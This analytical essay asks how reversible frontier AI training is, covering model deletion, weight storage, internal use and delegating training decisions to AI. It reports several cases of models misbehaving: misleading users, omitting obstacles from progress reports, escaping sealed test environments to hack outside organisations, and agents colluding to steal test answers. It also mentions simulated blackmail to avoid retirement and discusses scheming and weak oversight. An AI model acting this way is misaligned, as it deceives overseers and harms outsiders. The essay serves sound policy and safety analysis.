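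The announcements of 2026 nearly reversed this arrangement. OpenAI publicly described what its unreleased model could do in mathematics and roughly how much computing each result took, but it didn't name the model. Rivals learned a good deal about what was achievable, but anyone trying to establish where the weights were, or whether OpenAI had protected them, learned almost nothing.

Telling rivals about a dangerous model might sometimes discourage them. In the example with the skilled team, a rival that knows the capability is achievable should still stay out if the model would be worth less than 40 to it, and evidence that the first developer couldn't control its model might lower the value below 40. But the rival might decide that the first developer was careless and that its own staff would manage better. Giving the full evidence to a regulator avoids relying on the rival's judgement,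 provided the regulator has the power to stop the rival's run.

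## Whether a developer would delete a model it has paid for

A developer that finds something badly wrong with its new model can delete it in an afternoon if it knows where all the copies are, but it may well decide not to. The model was expensive, and because of competitive anchoring, customers may already expect something as good. Anyone who calls training reversible because the developer can delete the model is therefore also predicting that its managers will choose to do so.

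The prediction that a developer would delete a faulty model has to be very reliable. In the earlier worked example, a developer that could have learned the answer by waiting should train at once only if it would miss a serious fault at most about 0.5% of the time. A fault that managers know about and accept can do as much harm as one that nobody noticed, so the limit applies to the chance of missing a fault plus the chance of finding one and keeping the model anyway. It is hard to believe that any company is 99.5% certain to delete a valuable model after finding a serious fault in it.

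### Money already spent

People often carry on with a project because they have already put money into it, even when they would do better to stop, which is called the sunk-cost error. The psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer tested this in 1985 by asking people to imagine running a company that had put $10 million into developing a plane that radar can't detect. With the project 90% complete, a competitor starts selling a faster, cheaper plane that radar also can't detect. More than four in five people said they would spend the last 10% of the money to finish. Arkes and Blumer asked a separate group whether to spend $1 million on such a plane, with the same competitor but no earlier spending, and only about one in six said yes.

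Managers at an AI company could make the same mistake, especially if they had approved the training run themselves. But the questions were hypothetical, so the answers are only a rough guide to how a board would behave with real money.

A company can also keep a bad model without making any mistake. Once it has paid for training, the money is gone whether it keeps the model or deletes it, so a sensible manager ignores that cost and looks only at what the model will earn and cost from now on. Suppose that training costs 100, running the model costs 20 over its lifetime, and customers will pay 150 for it. The company also expects to lose something from harm the model does, for instance through lawsuits. (The figures are illustrative.)

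| Expected loss from harm | Net value if the company has not yet trained the model | Net value once it has | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 110 | Trains the model and keeps it |
| 80 | −50 | 50 | Would not train it today, but keeps it |
| 140 | −110 | −10 | Deletes it |

An expected loss above 30 would stop the company from training the model, but once the model is trained, the expected loss has to exceed 130 before the company would delete it. The difference is the cost of training, so the more expensive the run, the more harm a company will rationally tolerate once it is over. If the company bears only a tenth of the harm and other people bear the rest, the total expected harm has to exceed 1,300 before deletion is in the company's interest.

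We can tell the calculation from the error by asking whether the company would keep the model if it had received the weights for free. It would if the expected loss were 80, but not if it were 140. Managers who kept the model in the second case because of what it had cost them would be making the same mistake as the people who finished the plane.

A company can guard against the error by giving the decision to people who didn't approve the run. But the calculation changes only if the company has to pay for more of the harm or somebody outside can order it to delete the model.

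The example also leaves out an option that most companies would prefer, which is to stop offering the model, keep the files and try to fix it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI did roughly this in the autumn of 2026, when it scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an upgrade to its best public model, GPT-6 Astra. According to Digital Trends, the new version wrote better, handled complicated jobs on its own and was less likely to slack off on hard tasks. But in internal tests it sometimes misled users about what it had done, carried on with tasks without asking them, and used outside tools when this could be risky. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the new version also did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations.

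Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wants a model that keeps working when a task is difficult but also respects its limits, and that training it to be more persistent may have made it more likely to overstep them. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that the 20 September incident, after which OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, involved a different model.

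News of the cancellation came on 28 September, the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. Having no new model to show there was awkward, which makes the decision stronger evidence of caution.

But OpenAI cancelled a release. It did not announce that it had destroyed anything, and Digital Trends reports that it hopes to build future GPT-6 models from the same base model. If the costs were split roughly as they were for Olmo 3, where pretraining took 47 of the 56 days, OpenAI kept most of what it had paid for. It is also investigating what caused the faults, so it presumably still has the finished version too.

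GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Bloomberg doesn't say whether it has the same base model as the cancelled release. Olmo 3's pretraining alone took about seven weeks, so OpenAI probably didn't start a new base model after the cancellation, although it might already have been training another one.

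According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This fault seems similar to the one that stopped GPT-6.1, though it may be much milder, since the card compares the new model with GPT-6 rather than GPT-6.1. Still, a company that withholds a model and keeps working on it will soon have to decide again whether a similar fault is small enough to accept, and this time OpenAI decided that it was.

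The case is weak evidence about whether OpenAI would ever delete a model. Jain said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). A model can miss that bar and still be acceptable for testing or staff use. A model that misreports its work has a serious fault as a product, but few people would say its developer must destroy it for that.

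Anthropic has withheld models too. Besides Claude Mythos Preview, it described a stronger "Model 2" in an August 2026 risk report and said it had no current plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company was less confident in its assessment of this model than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in ability. I think this uncertainty makes deletion less likely, because managers would have to give up something of obvious value over a danger that nobody can measure.

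The Free Press Journal notes that major developers rarely even shelve a model on safety grounds. The closest thing to a deletion in these cases is Anthropic discarding three days of Mythos Preview's training, and Anthropic still had the model. A company might also delete a model without telling anyone, so outsiders can't tell from the public cases how often it happens.

### What a company would give up

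A model can earn money even while its developer withholds it from the public. In April, Fortune (2026) suggested that Mythos Preview might be too dangerous and too expensive to sell widely as it stood, but Anthropic was already working on safeguards, and models tend to get cheaper to run. Early estimates suggested that Anthropic could charge its partner organisations about five times as much for Mythos Preview as for Opus, its previous top model, once they had used up $100 million of free access. A company in that position has good commercial reasons to wait until it can sell the model widely, and almost none to delete it.

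A company that deleted its flagship model could lose sales worth many times what it spent on training, and those sales are a much better reason to hesitate than the sunk cost. According to Anthropic's prospectus, as reported in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, more than 80% of the latest quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports revenue of $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $16.96 billion in the third, so those models brought in more than $9 billion whichever quarter the figure covers. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

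Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic also tells investors its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. Deleting a model would usually set the company back further than a pause, because it would have to train a replacement. Its bills would continue in the meantime, and by the end of September it had committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing.

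Anthropic could afford to lose one model, though. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It would mainly be afraid of falling behind. As thezvi reads the prospectus, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use its models to build better ones. It could still use a model that way after withholding it from customers, so deleting the model would set the company back far more than withholding it.

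Anthropic's shareholders would find it hard to punish managers for deleting a profitable model. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its investors' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose. The founders also control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. This leaves managers unusually free to delete a model, but it also means outside shareholders can't force them to.

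### Deletion ordered by law

A regulator can order a deletion that the company would not choose. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, first did this in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had misused data about Facebook users. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) describes how the FTC has since come to issue such orders regularly. A company that deletes only the data can keep profiting from a model trained on it, because the model works without the data.

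The Cambridge Analytica order covered any work product, including algorithms, that "originated, in whole or in part, from" the data. Later orders use similar language. Read literally, this wording would cover a student model trained on the first model's answers, and perhaps the data that either model generated. Both survive when a company erases only its final weights.

Wilf-Townsend thinks the remedy is useful but potentially far too harsh. He calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule, because a company must destroy the whole model if any of its training data was unlawful. Suppose the unlawful part is 0.01% of the data behind a model that cost $200 million. If all the data were equally useful, that part would account for $20,000 of the cost, but the company would lose the full $200 million. The rule applies regardless of whether the data made the model more valuable or more harmful,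 or whether the company knew it was breaking the law.

FTC officials compare deletion to disgorgement, an older remedy that makes wrongdoers hand over what they gained. But courts must keep disgorgement in proportion to the gain, and someone must show that the gain came from the wrongdoing. Wilf-Townsend accepts that deletion was plausibly reasonable in the FTC's cases so far. He worries more about private lawsuits over huge models, where the threat of deletion could turn a small claim into one that endangers the company. When he wrote, no court had ruled on the remedy and no statute specifically addressed it. He wants judges to consider how blameworthy the company was, compare the hardship deletion would cause with the hardship it would prevent, and look for narrower remedies.

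These orders concern how a company made its model, so they wouldn't apply to a dangerous model trained entirely on lawful data. A safety order would also need a different test, because a company that did nothing wrong may still have a model too dangerous to keep. The comparison of hardships would suit a safety order better, since it includes harm to third parties.

Ignoring the model's value, which is what Wilf-Townsend most dislikes about the rule, would be an advantage in one kind of safety rule. If a developer and a regulator agreed before the training run that certain test results would mean deletion, the developer couldn't argue afterwards that the model was too valuable to delete. This would be fair only if the tests were reliable. They may not be, and a false alarm would permanently destroy a harmless model.

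### The case for keeping the weights

Deletion is irreversible. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases or puts to significant internal use "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". *On model weight preservation*, by the blogger haggstrom, gives the company's reasons. Some users miss old models, and researchers need them for comparisons. A model may behave dangerously to avoid retirement, as when models attempted blackmail in simulated tests. Retiring a model might also harm it, if AI systems can be harmed at all.

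haggstrom finds most of this persuasive but objects to the point about dangerous behaviour, on the grounds that a developer should never have deployed a model it needs to placate. He also describes a case in which he thinks Anthropic should break its promise. Suppose that staff discover, months after deployment, that a model is extremely good at designing biological weapons. If the company keeps the weights, somebody might steal them, or the model might copy itself out. Since he considers this scenario plausible, he concludes that Anthropic shouldn't have made the promise.

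The promise probably doesn't cover a model that fails its tests before staff have used it much, so that model could still be deleted. Deletion would also undo the most at that stage. Once staff have used the model more, the promise is another reason to keep it. The promise clearly covers Mythos Preview, which Anthropic uses heavily inside the company.

A faulty model is also evidence. Logs record what GPT-6.1 Astra did in its tests, but only someone with the weights can rerun those tests with different instructions or examine the network for signs of what produced the deception. Outside investigators may want the same access. Florida's attorney general has been suing OpenAI since June 2026, according to Digital Trends, and deleting a model relevant to a lawsuit might count as destroying evidence.

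How much a developer loses by deleting a model depends on whether it would later want the model's abilities or that exact model. If it has kept the training recipe, it can train a similar model later, probably for much less money. But the new model would not be identical, and the fault that researchers wanted to study might not appear. Keeping the model risks theft, which the developer cannot undo. That risk seems a good enough reason to accept the loss of evidence when a model could help to kill large numbers of people, but not when it exaggerates how much work it has done.

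### Erasing compared with sealed storage

A reader of Haggstrom's essay suggested, as a compromise, keeping the dangerous model in a secure facility with no network connection, letting safety researchers study it there for a while, and setting a date for permanent deletion.

| | Erasing every copy | Sealed storage |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Almost nothing at first, but a new training run if anyone needs the model again | Cheap disks, plus guards, a secure building and chips for the researchers |
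| Exposure to theft | Ends, unless a copy has already left | Continues at a lower rate |
| Chance of later use | Only if somebody trains the model again | Depends on who can open the store |
| Evidence | Logs and test results only | The model itself |

The cost of storage hardly matters. At two cents per gigabyte a month, a two-terabyte file costs about $480 a year. Keeping the file in a guarded building costs far more, but probably still little compared with the training run.

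The risk of theft may also be tolerable. In the earlier example, a model on the company's ordinary servers had a 4% chance of theft each year, or 2% over six months. If sealing the model cut the rate to 0.2% a year, ten years of storage would carry the same 2% risk. Nobody has measured either rate. A stolen copy also becomes less useful over time, because open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Yeni Şafak cites. After a few years a thief could probably download a better model for free, unless the sealed model had an ability that every other developer was also withholding.

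A greater danger than theft is that the company will put the stored model back into use itself. It might do so because a rival has released something similar, or because new managers see an idle asset. If the company went bankrupt, its creditors might want to sell the weights. If the chance that somebody puts the model back into use is 5% each year, the chance over ten years is about 40%, which is twenty times the chance of theft. Some of those decisions would be sensible, because safeguards may have improved by then, but the company would be making them under the same commercial pressure that kept it from deleting the model.

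The company could give up sole control by encrypting the weights and splitting the key into three parts, any two of which open the file. It would keep one part and give the others to an outside auditor and a regulator. The company could then not reopen the model alone, and a thief who took the disks would need two parts of the key to use them. Deletion would also be easier, because once two holders had destroyed their parts, nobody could read the file, wherever the disks were. This works only if the company has first erased every unencrypted copy, so it still needs a complete register of copies.

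An expiry date deals with the reluctance to delete, because nobody has to decide to destroy a valuable model. The holders could keep their parts of the key on devices that erase themselves after, say, two years unless all three agree to an extension. If they did nothing, the model would become unreadable. A company should also accept this more readily than immediate deletion, since in two years it will probably earn most of its revenue from newer models. Anthropic could not set such a date for a model it had released or used heavily without making an exception to its promise to preserve such models.

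## What the model does inside the company before deletion

A model in a sealed store can't do any more work, but the company keeps using the code and data it has already produced. Researchers may also have planned new experiments around its results or let it grade other models' answers. Grading is easy to overlook because it produces only scores, but if those scores are the rewards in reinforcement learning, a grader that is lenient about cheating will tend to produce a model that cheats.

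How much of the model's work the company has to undo depends on why it is deleting the model. If the model is too good at breaking into computers, the billing software it wrote is probably fine. If it deceived the people it worked for, all its work is suspect, including any safety tests it ran on other models.

### How much of the work AI does

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The figure is the share of lines merged for production use that the company can attribute to Claude. Anthropic calls it conservative, partly because its system for attributing lines has gaps and partly because ordinary software automatically generated some of the lines not attributed to Claude. With such gaps, a company trying to undo a model's work would be unable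 to list every line the model had written.

In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

Code is only part of the work, so the company has also built an R&D Automation Index, introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index rates research and development tasks on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the task, to AL5, where AI works with no person involved. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

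Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, and used its own models to make the ratings. The models could be wrong about how much they contribute, and office messages are an incomplete record of who did what. If the method stayed the same, rating errors alone would not easily explain a rise from under 1% to 26%, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

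METR, an outside organization, checked the overall effect by spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI. Staff who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, but this figure came from informal polls and interviews, and earlier METR research found that developers can overestimate such gains.

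At 1.9 times the old pace, three months of work produces about 2.7 extra months of progress. If half of that is due to AI, a company that used AI for three months and then deleted the model would still be roughly six weeks ahead of where it would have been without AI. Older models would have provided some of the same help, so the deleted model's own contribution would be smaller.

The progress a model helps make also goes into building other models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training an unreleased Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. If staff had found a serious fault in Model 2 at the end of October, they would have had to work out what Model 2 had contributed to the other two. Anthropic's planned 14-day wait would leave a little time to find such faults before a model is used to build others.

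### Traits that pass through generated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. Because of it, a company that trains a student model on a teacher's answers can't rely as safely as it might hope on inspecting the data to keep the skills and screen out the faults.

In a typical version of the experiment, the researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and separators, then train a student model on the rest without showing it the instruction about cats. After this training, the student sometimes becomes much more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal, even though a person reading the numbers would see no reference to cats.

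Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed from teacher to student only when both came from the same base model. This is probably because two such models start with nearly the same weights, so adjusting the student to imitate the teacher's numbers also makes it more like the teacher in other ways. A student with a different base model can learn the same numbers without picking up those other similarities.

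Later work suggests that the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, traced it to LoRA, a cheap way of fine-tuning a model. LoRA leaves the original table of weights, W₀, alone and adds a correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

Here B is a table with only r columns, A is a table with only r rows, and α sets the size of the correction. The number r is called the rank. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

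Nief and colleagues tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3-4B, at a range of ranks. The trait usually passed most strongly at a middle rank, which differed by animal, and did not pass when they fine-tuned all the weights. They didn't find the effect in another open model, Llama 3.1.

Whether the students showed the trait also depended on the instructions they saw. In one test, researchers trained Qwen students with a standing instruction that called them ChatGPT. With that instruction, students trained at rank 8 mentioned wolves in about 98% of their answers to the test questions. With an instruction that called them Qwen, they mentioned wolves in about 1%. Anyone who tested them only with the second instruction would have missed the trait.

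If the effect disappears whenever a developer trains all the weights, it is a fairly minor concern for a company building its next flagship model. But the evidence comes from small models and harmless preferences. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't publish how that service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the same explanation applies there.

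Deleting a teacher model does not delete its students, so the company has to check them separately for hidden traits. Because passing on these traits requires a shared base model, the company can start with students built from the same base as the teacher. If OpenAI builds later GPT-6 models from the same base as the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, hidden traits could in principle pass between those models through generated data. The traits would be less likely to reach a successor with a newly trained base model.

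A company can also delete the teacher too early. According to Nief and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues found that the trait passes to the student through the tokens that the two models would have predicted differently. Leaving those tokens out of training removed the effect. A company has to run the teacher to find those tokens, so it would do better to keep the teacher in sealed storage until it has checked the students and, if necessary, retrained them.

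Many faults can pass from a teacher model to its students without a hidden channel. A student trained on a teacher's insecure code will learn to write insecure code. Pu and colleagues note that there is still little evidence of researchers repairing faults across a series of successor systems.

### Effects on outsiders

A model can also harm people outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability. They included the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had removed their safeguards for the test. The models were loose on the internet for several days before OpenAI realised. They also hacked other companies and compromised data belonging to a customer of yet another company.

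METR investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings that August. An agent here is a running copy of a model that carries out a task by itself. METR counted about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack without being told to. The Center for AI Safety writes that the models were trying to steal the test answers, while METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

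Anthropic then checked its own records and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations from supposedly sealed environments, in incidents going back to April. One model had tried to access money without permission and uploaded malicious code to a public software repository. The code ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

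The damage seems to have been limited in all these cases, but deleting the models would not have recovered the data or cleaned the 15 systems. The owners of those systems have to do that, and they can start only once they learn of the intrusion. In Anthropic's earliest case, that may have taken about three months. The models did this while their developers were still testing them, before anyone could fairly say the company had decided to keep them.

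### Rules on internal use

Laws that apply only when a company releases a model would miss most of these effects. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, made this argument in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). A company could keep its best systems to itself and use them to automate its own research. It might then lose control of them, or gain a great deal of power, before any outsider noticed. Apollo recommended that companies set rules on who may use internal models and for what, create an internal body to oversee this, and share selected information with governments.

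California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers' internal use of their own models. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's emergency services office. The Act doesn't require developers to get permission before their staff use a model, or to be able to undo the model's work.

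The European Union's AI Act imposes its duties for general-purpose models mainly when a developer places them on the market. According to its preamble, these duties should not apply to a developer's own model used purely for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company could dispute whether writing the code for its next product counts as essential.

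Members of Congress have proposed stronger powers. According to the Center for AI Safety, the Frontier Act would let the American government suspend the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. Either bill could stop a model from doing further work, but the code and data it had already produced would stay in use unless the government could also order their removal.

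A government using such powers would also need to know what is happening inside the company. *When AI Builds AI*, by the Georgetown research centre CSET, says that evidence about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how far companies have automated this work, whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, and whether oversight keeps pace. Companies could publish these measures regularly, as Anthropic has begun to do.

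METR's work at Anthropic gives an idea of what outsiders can learn with much better access than usual. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its models posed a low catastrophic risk as of 15 July. But it thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. It also found that the public version of the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

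Readers can't check much of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. That worry is reasonable, given how much rivals learn from one another's successes. But the public must therefore rely on the word of METR, which at least receives no payment from Anthropic.

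### Whether human review makes the work safe to keep

A sceptic could say that the company doesn't need to trace what the model did before deletion, because people review the model's work before the company relies on it, and deleting the model doesn't make good code any worse.

A company can check some of a model's work, such as a formal proof, without trusting the model. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years. Anyone can confirm that the errors have fallen without trusting Claude. But the error rate doesn't show whether a fix also opened a security hole, so a company that deleted a model for deception would still have to review its fixes.

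The larger difficulty is the amount of code to review. Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck. Suppose an engineer in 2024 spent a fifth of each day reviewing a colleague's code. If the colleague now produces eight times as much, equally careful review takes 1.6 days for each day of the colleague's output. The engineer must either read less carefully or hand some of the reviewing to an AI.

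Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer that reads every proposed code change. The company estimates that this tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Those bugs had passed the existing checks, so the reviewer is useful, but it would have missed most of them. Anthropic also made the model that writes the code, so the two may share some blind spots. If the company deletes the reviewing model, it will also have to check every change that model approved.

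In August about 30,000 of Anthropic's agents were at work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. It examined more than a billion decisions that month and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. Mint reports that a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of these reach a person. This may be a sensible way to look for dangerous behaviour, but it involves people checking very little of the work.

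Human review is weakest for training data. A person could read every number in the subliminal learning experiments and approve them all. Grades are nearly as hard to check, because a grader can lean slightly in one direction across thousands of doubtful decisions while making each one look reasonable. A company can therefore keep reviewed code with some confidence if the code has a narrow purpose and independent tests, but human review gives it much less reason to keep a dataset or a student model.

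### Three policies for a new model

A developer can limit what it would later have to undo by limiting how it uses the model. The developer could test the model in isolation and then delete it, use it for a few listed tasks while keeping records, or let staff use it throughout the company.

| Policy | What staff would have to trace | What they would have to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Testing in isolation, then deletion | Saved answers, test logs and any contact with outside systems | Almost nothing if the isolation held; otherwise, harm to outsiders |
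| Limited tasks with records | The listed code, datasets, experiments and grades, and anything built on them | Code to remove or rewrite, results to repeat, and student models to train again |
| Use throughout the company | Most code merged since the model arrived, research decisions, and every model it helped to train or grade | In practice, company systems and later models, back to the day it arrived |

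Testing in isolation comes closest to being reversible, if the isolation works. The models that attacked Hugging Face were also supposed to be isolated, so a developer would need much stronger barriers than OpenAI had in July. The developer would also learn less about the model, because a short test might miss the kind of behaviour that staff noticed in Claude Mythos Preview only over several weeks.

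Limited use lets the developer see the model do real work while keeping the clean-up manageable. Staff would label each output with the exact model version when the model produces it, since nobody can reliably work that out afterwards. OpenAI's guideline that staff should be able to identify every downstream use of a misaligned model would require something like this labelling.

The records also have to cover what other people build on the model's work, which can grow quickly. Suppose the model produces 100 pieces of work, and each week staff build one new piece on every affected piece. After six weeks there are 6,400 pieces to check. If the company lets staff build on only one affected piece in ten each week, there are about 177. Restricting reuse may therefore do more for reversibility than restricting the number of tasks. Banning the use of the new model to train or grade other models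 would probably help most, because a company can rarely remove one influence from a finished set of weights the way it can remove a piece of code.

Once a company uses a model throughout its work, it can completely reverse the model's effects only in theory. Software companies keep old versions of their code, so they could restore everything to the day before the model arrived, but they would lose what people had written since then, along with security fixes they badly need. A company would more likely search for the worst problems and accept the rest. If the model had deceived people, nobody could tell how much the search had missed.

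According to Mills, some insiders now want to keep the most powerful models inside the companies permanently and offer outsiders only products made with them. That would protect against misuse by customers, but it would also make company-wide use of dangerous models normal. Anthropic's 14-day wait, which exempts safety and security research, is closer to limited use. After the 14 days, staff can use the model to work on its successor, and each week of use adds to what the company could not undo.

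## Whether an AI may decide when to train its successor

At present, people decide when a company trains its next model. That could change fairly soon, since Claude already led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, according to the company's own index. A system that plans experiments and assigns chips to them is close to choosing when the next big run starts. Scheduling training runs involves several powers, and people can undo some of them much more fully than others.

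### The powers within scheduling

| Power | What people can undo | What they can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the order of approved jobs | The order, by changing the queue | Days lost by the jobs that waited |
| Pausing a run or rolling it back | Almost everything, by resuming from a saved checkpoint | Lost days, and discarded work if nobody kept the later checkpoints |
| Extending a run past its planned end | The weights, by returning to the checkpoint from the planned end | The extra computing time, and the effects of any new capability |
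| Starting a run expected to exceed current capability | The weights, if the developer still holds every copy | Theft, what rivals have learned and the model's work inside the company |
| Deleting a model | Nothing directly, though the developer may be able to train a similar one | The loss of that exact model as evidence |

Letting an AI order a queue of approved jobs may be harmless, but it can become dangerous if those jobs include the successor's training run, because the AI then decides when that run begins. It could also schedule the safety tests last, so that the run starts before anyone has the results. To prevent this, people would have to attach conditions when they approve the run, such as an earliest start date and a list of tests that must finish first.

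Extensions add up in a similar way. An AI that may lengthen a run by 10% could do it ten times, and the run would then use about 2.6 times the computation that people had approved. A limit on each extension is therefore enough only if there is also a limit on the total.

### The case for delegation

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* makes the fullest argument for handing such decisions to AI. It defines deferring as letting AI systems do almost all the work of building more capable and better aligned successors, deal with outside dangers, and make strategic decisions, including when to advance capabilities.

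Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use potentially untrustworthy AI systems, expects that developers will find it increasingly hard to compete without deferring to AI, and that people will be unable to constrain sufficiently capable systems. A developer would then do best to defer to systems only slightly above the minimum capability needed for the job. Weaker systems are easier to test and less likely to be scheming, which means secretly pursuing their own goals. They could still be more than 30 times as fast as people. At that speed, a system could spend the equivalent of two and a half years of human thought in one month on whether to build a stronger model.

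If the systems were good enough at the start, even if not perfect, they would use their time to make the next generation wiser and more trustworthy, and that generation would do the same. Redwood Research calls this a "Basin of Good Deference", because a ball that starts anywhere inside a basin rolls towards the middle. Its author guesses that systems with a good start would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only a small or moderate lead, such as a month, over outside dangers.

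That guess depends on large assumptions. The essay mostly sets scheming aside as a separate problem, and it says that deferring in a rush "poses huge risks" and that more time would be much better.

Supporters of delegation can also point out that the people who now decide leak secrets, make mistakes and sometimes want to release a product before a rival does. On this argument, a developer should hand over the decision once an AI is at least as competent as these people at everything the decision involves, and will remain at least as trustworthy until the task is done. Competence is easier to establish than trustworthiness, because a scheming AI would try to look trustworthy in every test.

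A Redwood Research essay allows for partial deference, in which AI systems take over some tasks while people keep others. If the systems were safe to rely on for everything except strategy, people could go on making the strategic choices. The essay also says that people should decide whether and how to make the systems more capable until the systems are better at judging this. Starting a successor's training is such a decision, so even this case for delegation would leave it with people until quite late.

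### Handing over decisions and handing over trust

In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, distinguishes handing over decisions from handing over trust, which people often confuse. He says that people hand over a decision when an AI makes it in practice, even if somebody still has to approve it. They hand over trust when an AI could seriously harm them if it chose to and they rely on it not to.

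His example of the former is a child king with a Grand Vizier. The king has the legal authority, but to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour, we would study the vizier. Similarly, if a manager approves every training date that an AI recommends, we can predict the dates by studying the AI, and we learn very little from the manager's signature.

Managers can choose when to train a successor and still hand over trust to an AI, possibly without anyone deciding to. This happens if an AI writes the training code, prepares the data and tests the result, because it could sabotage any of these steps without the managers noticing. In *AI 2027*, the large handover of trust comes when a model called Agent-4 gets the job of designing and aligning its successor, months before AI systems make society's most important decisions.

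A developer can also let an AI make a decision without trusting it much. People might fix the size, data and security measures of a training run, use hardware that blocks anything larger, and let the AI choose any starting date in March. If it chooses badly, the company loses a few weeks.

Even an honest and obedient AI may be the wrong one to decide when to train its successor. Kokotajlo compares such an AI to a chief executive who never lies to the board but takes bigger risks than the board would like. The AI could be open about its reasons for starting a training run and still accept a chance of disaster that most people would refuse.

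One commenter on the essay finds the idea of handing over trust vague. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, yet nobody says that the shareholders have "handed off trust" to them. The commenter would rather ask how much oversight there is and how well the checks work. This seems more useful for training runs, because a company can test the answer. It could mix deliberately bad plans into the AI's recommendations and count how many the managers approve. If they approve 15 out of 20, the company has handed over the decision, regardless of its rules.

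Another commenter asks about a president who makes all his own decisions but bases them on an AI's briefings. Managers are in much the same position if they choose a training date based on tests that the AI ran and summarised. They would need at least some evidence from another source.

### Errors that reach the successor

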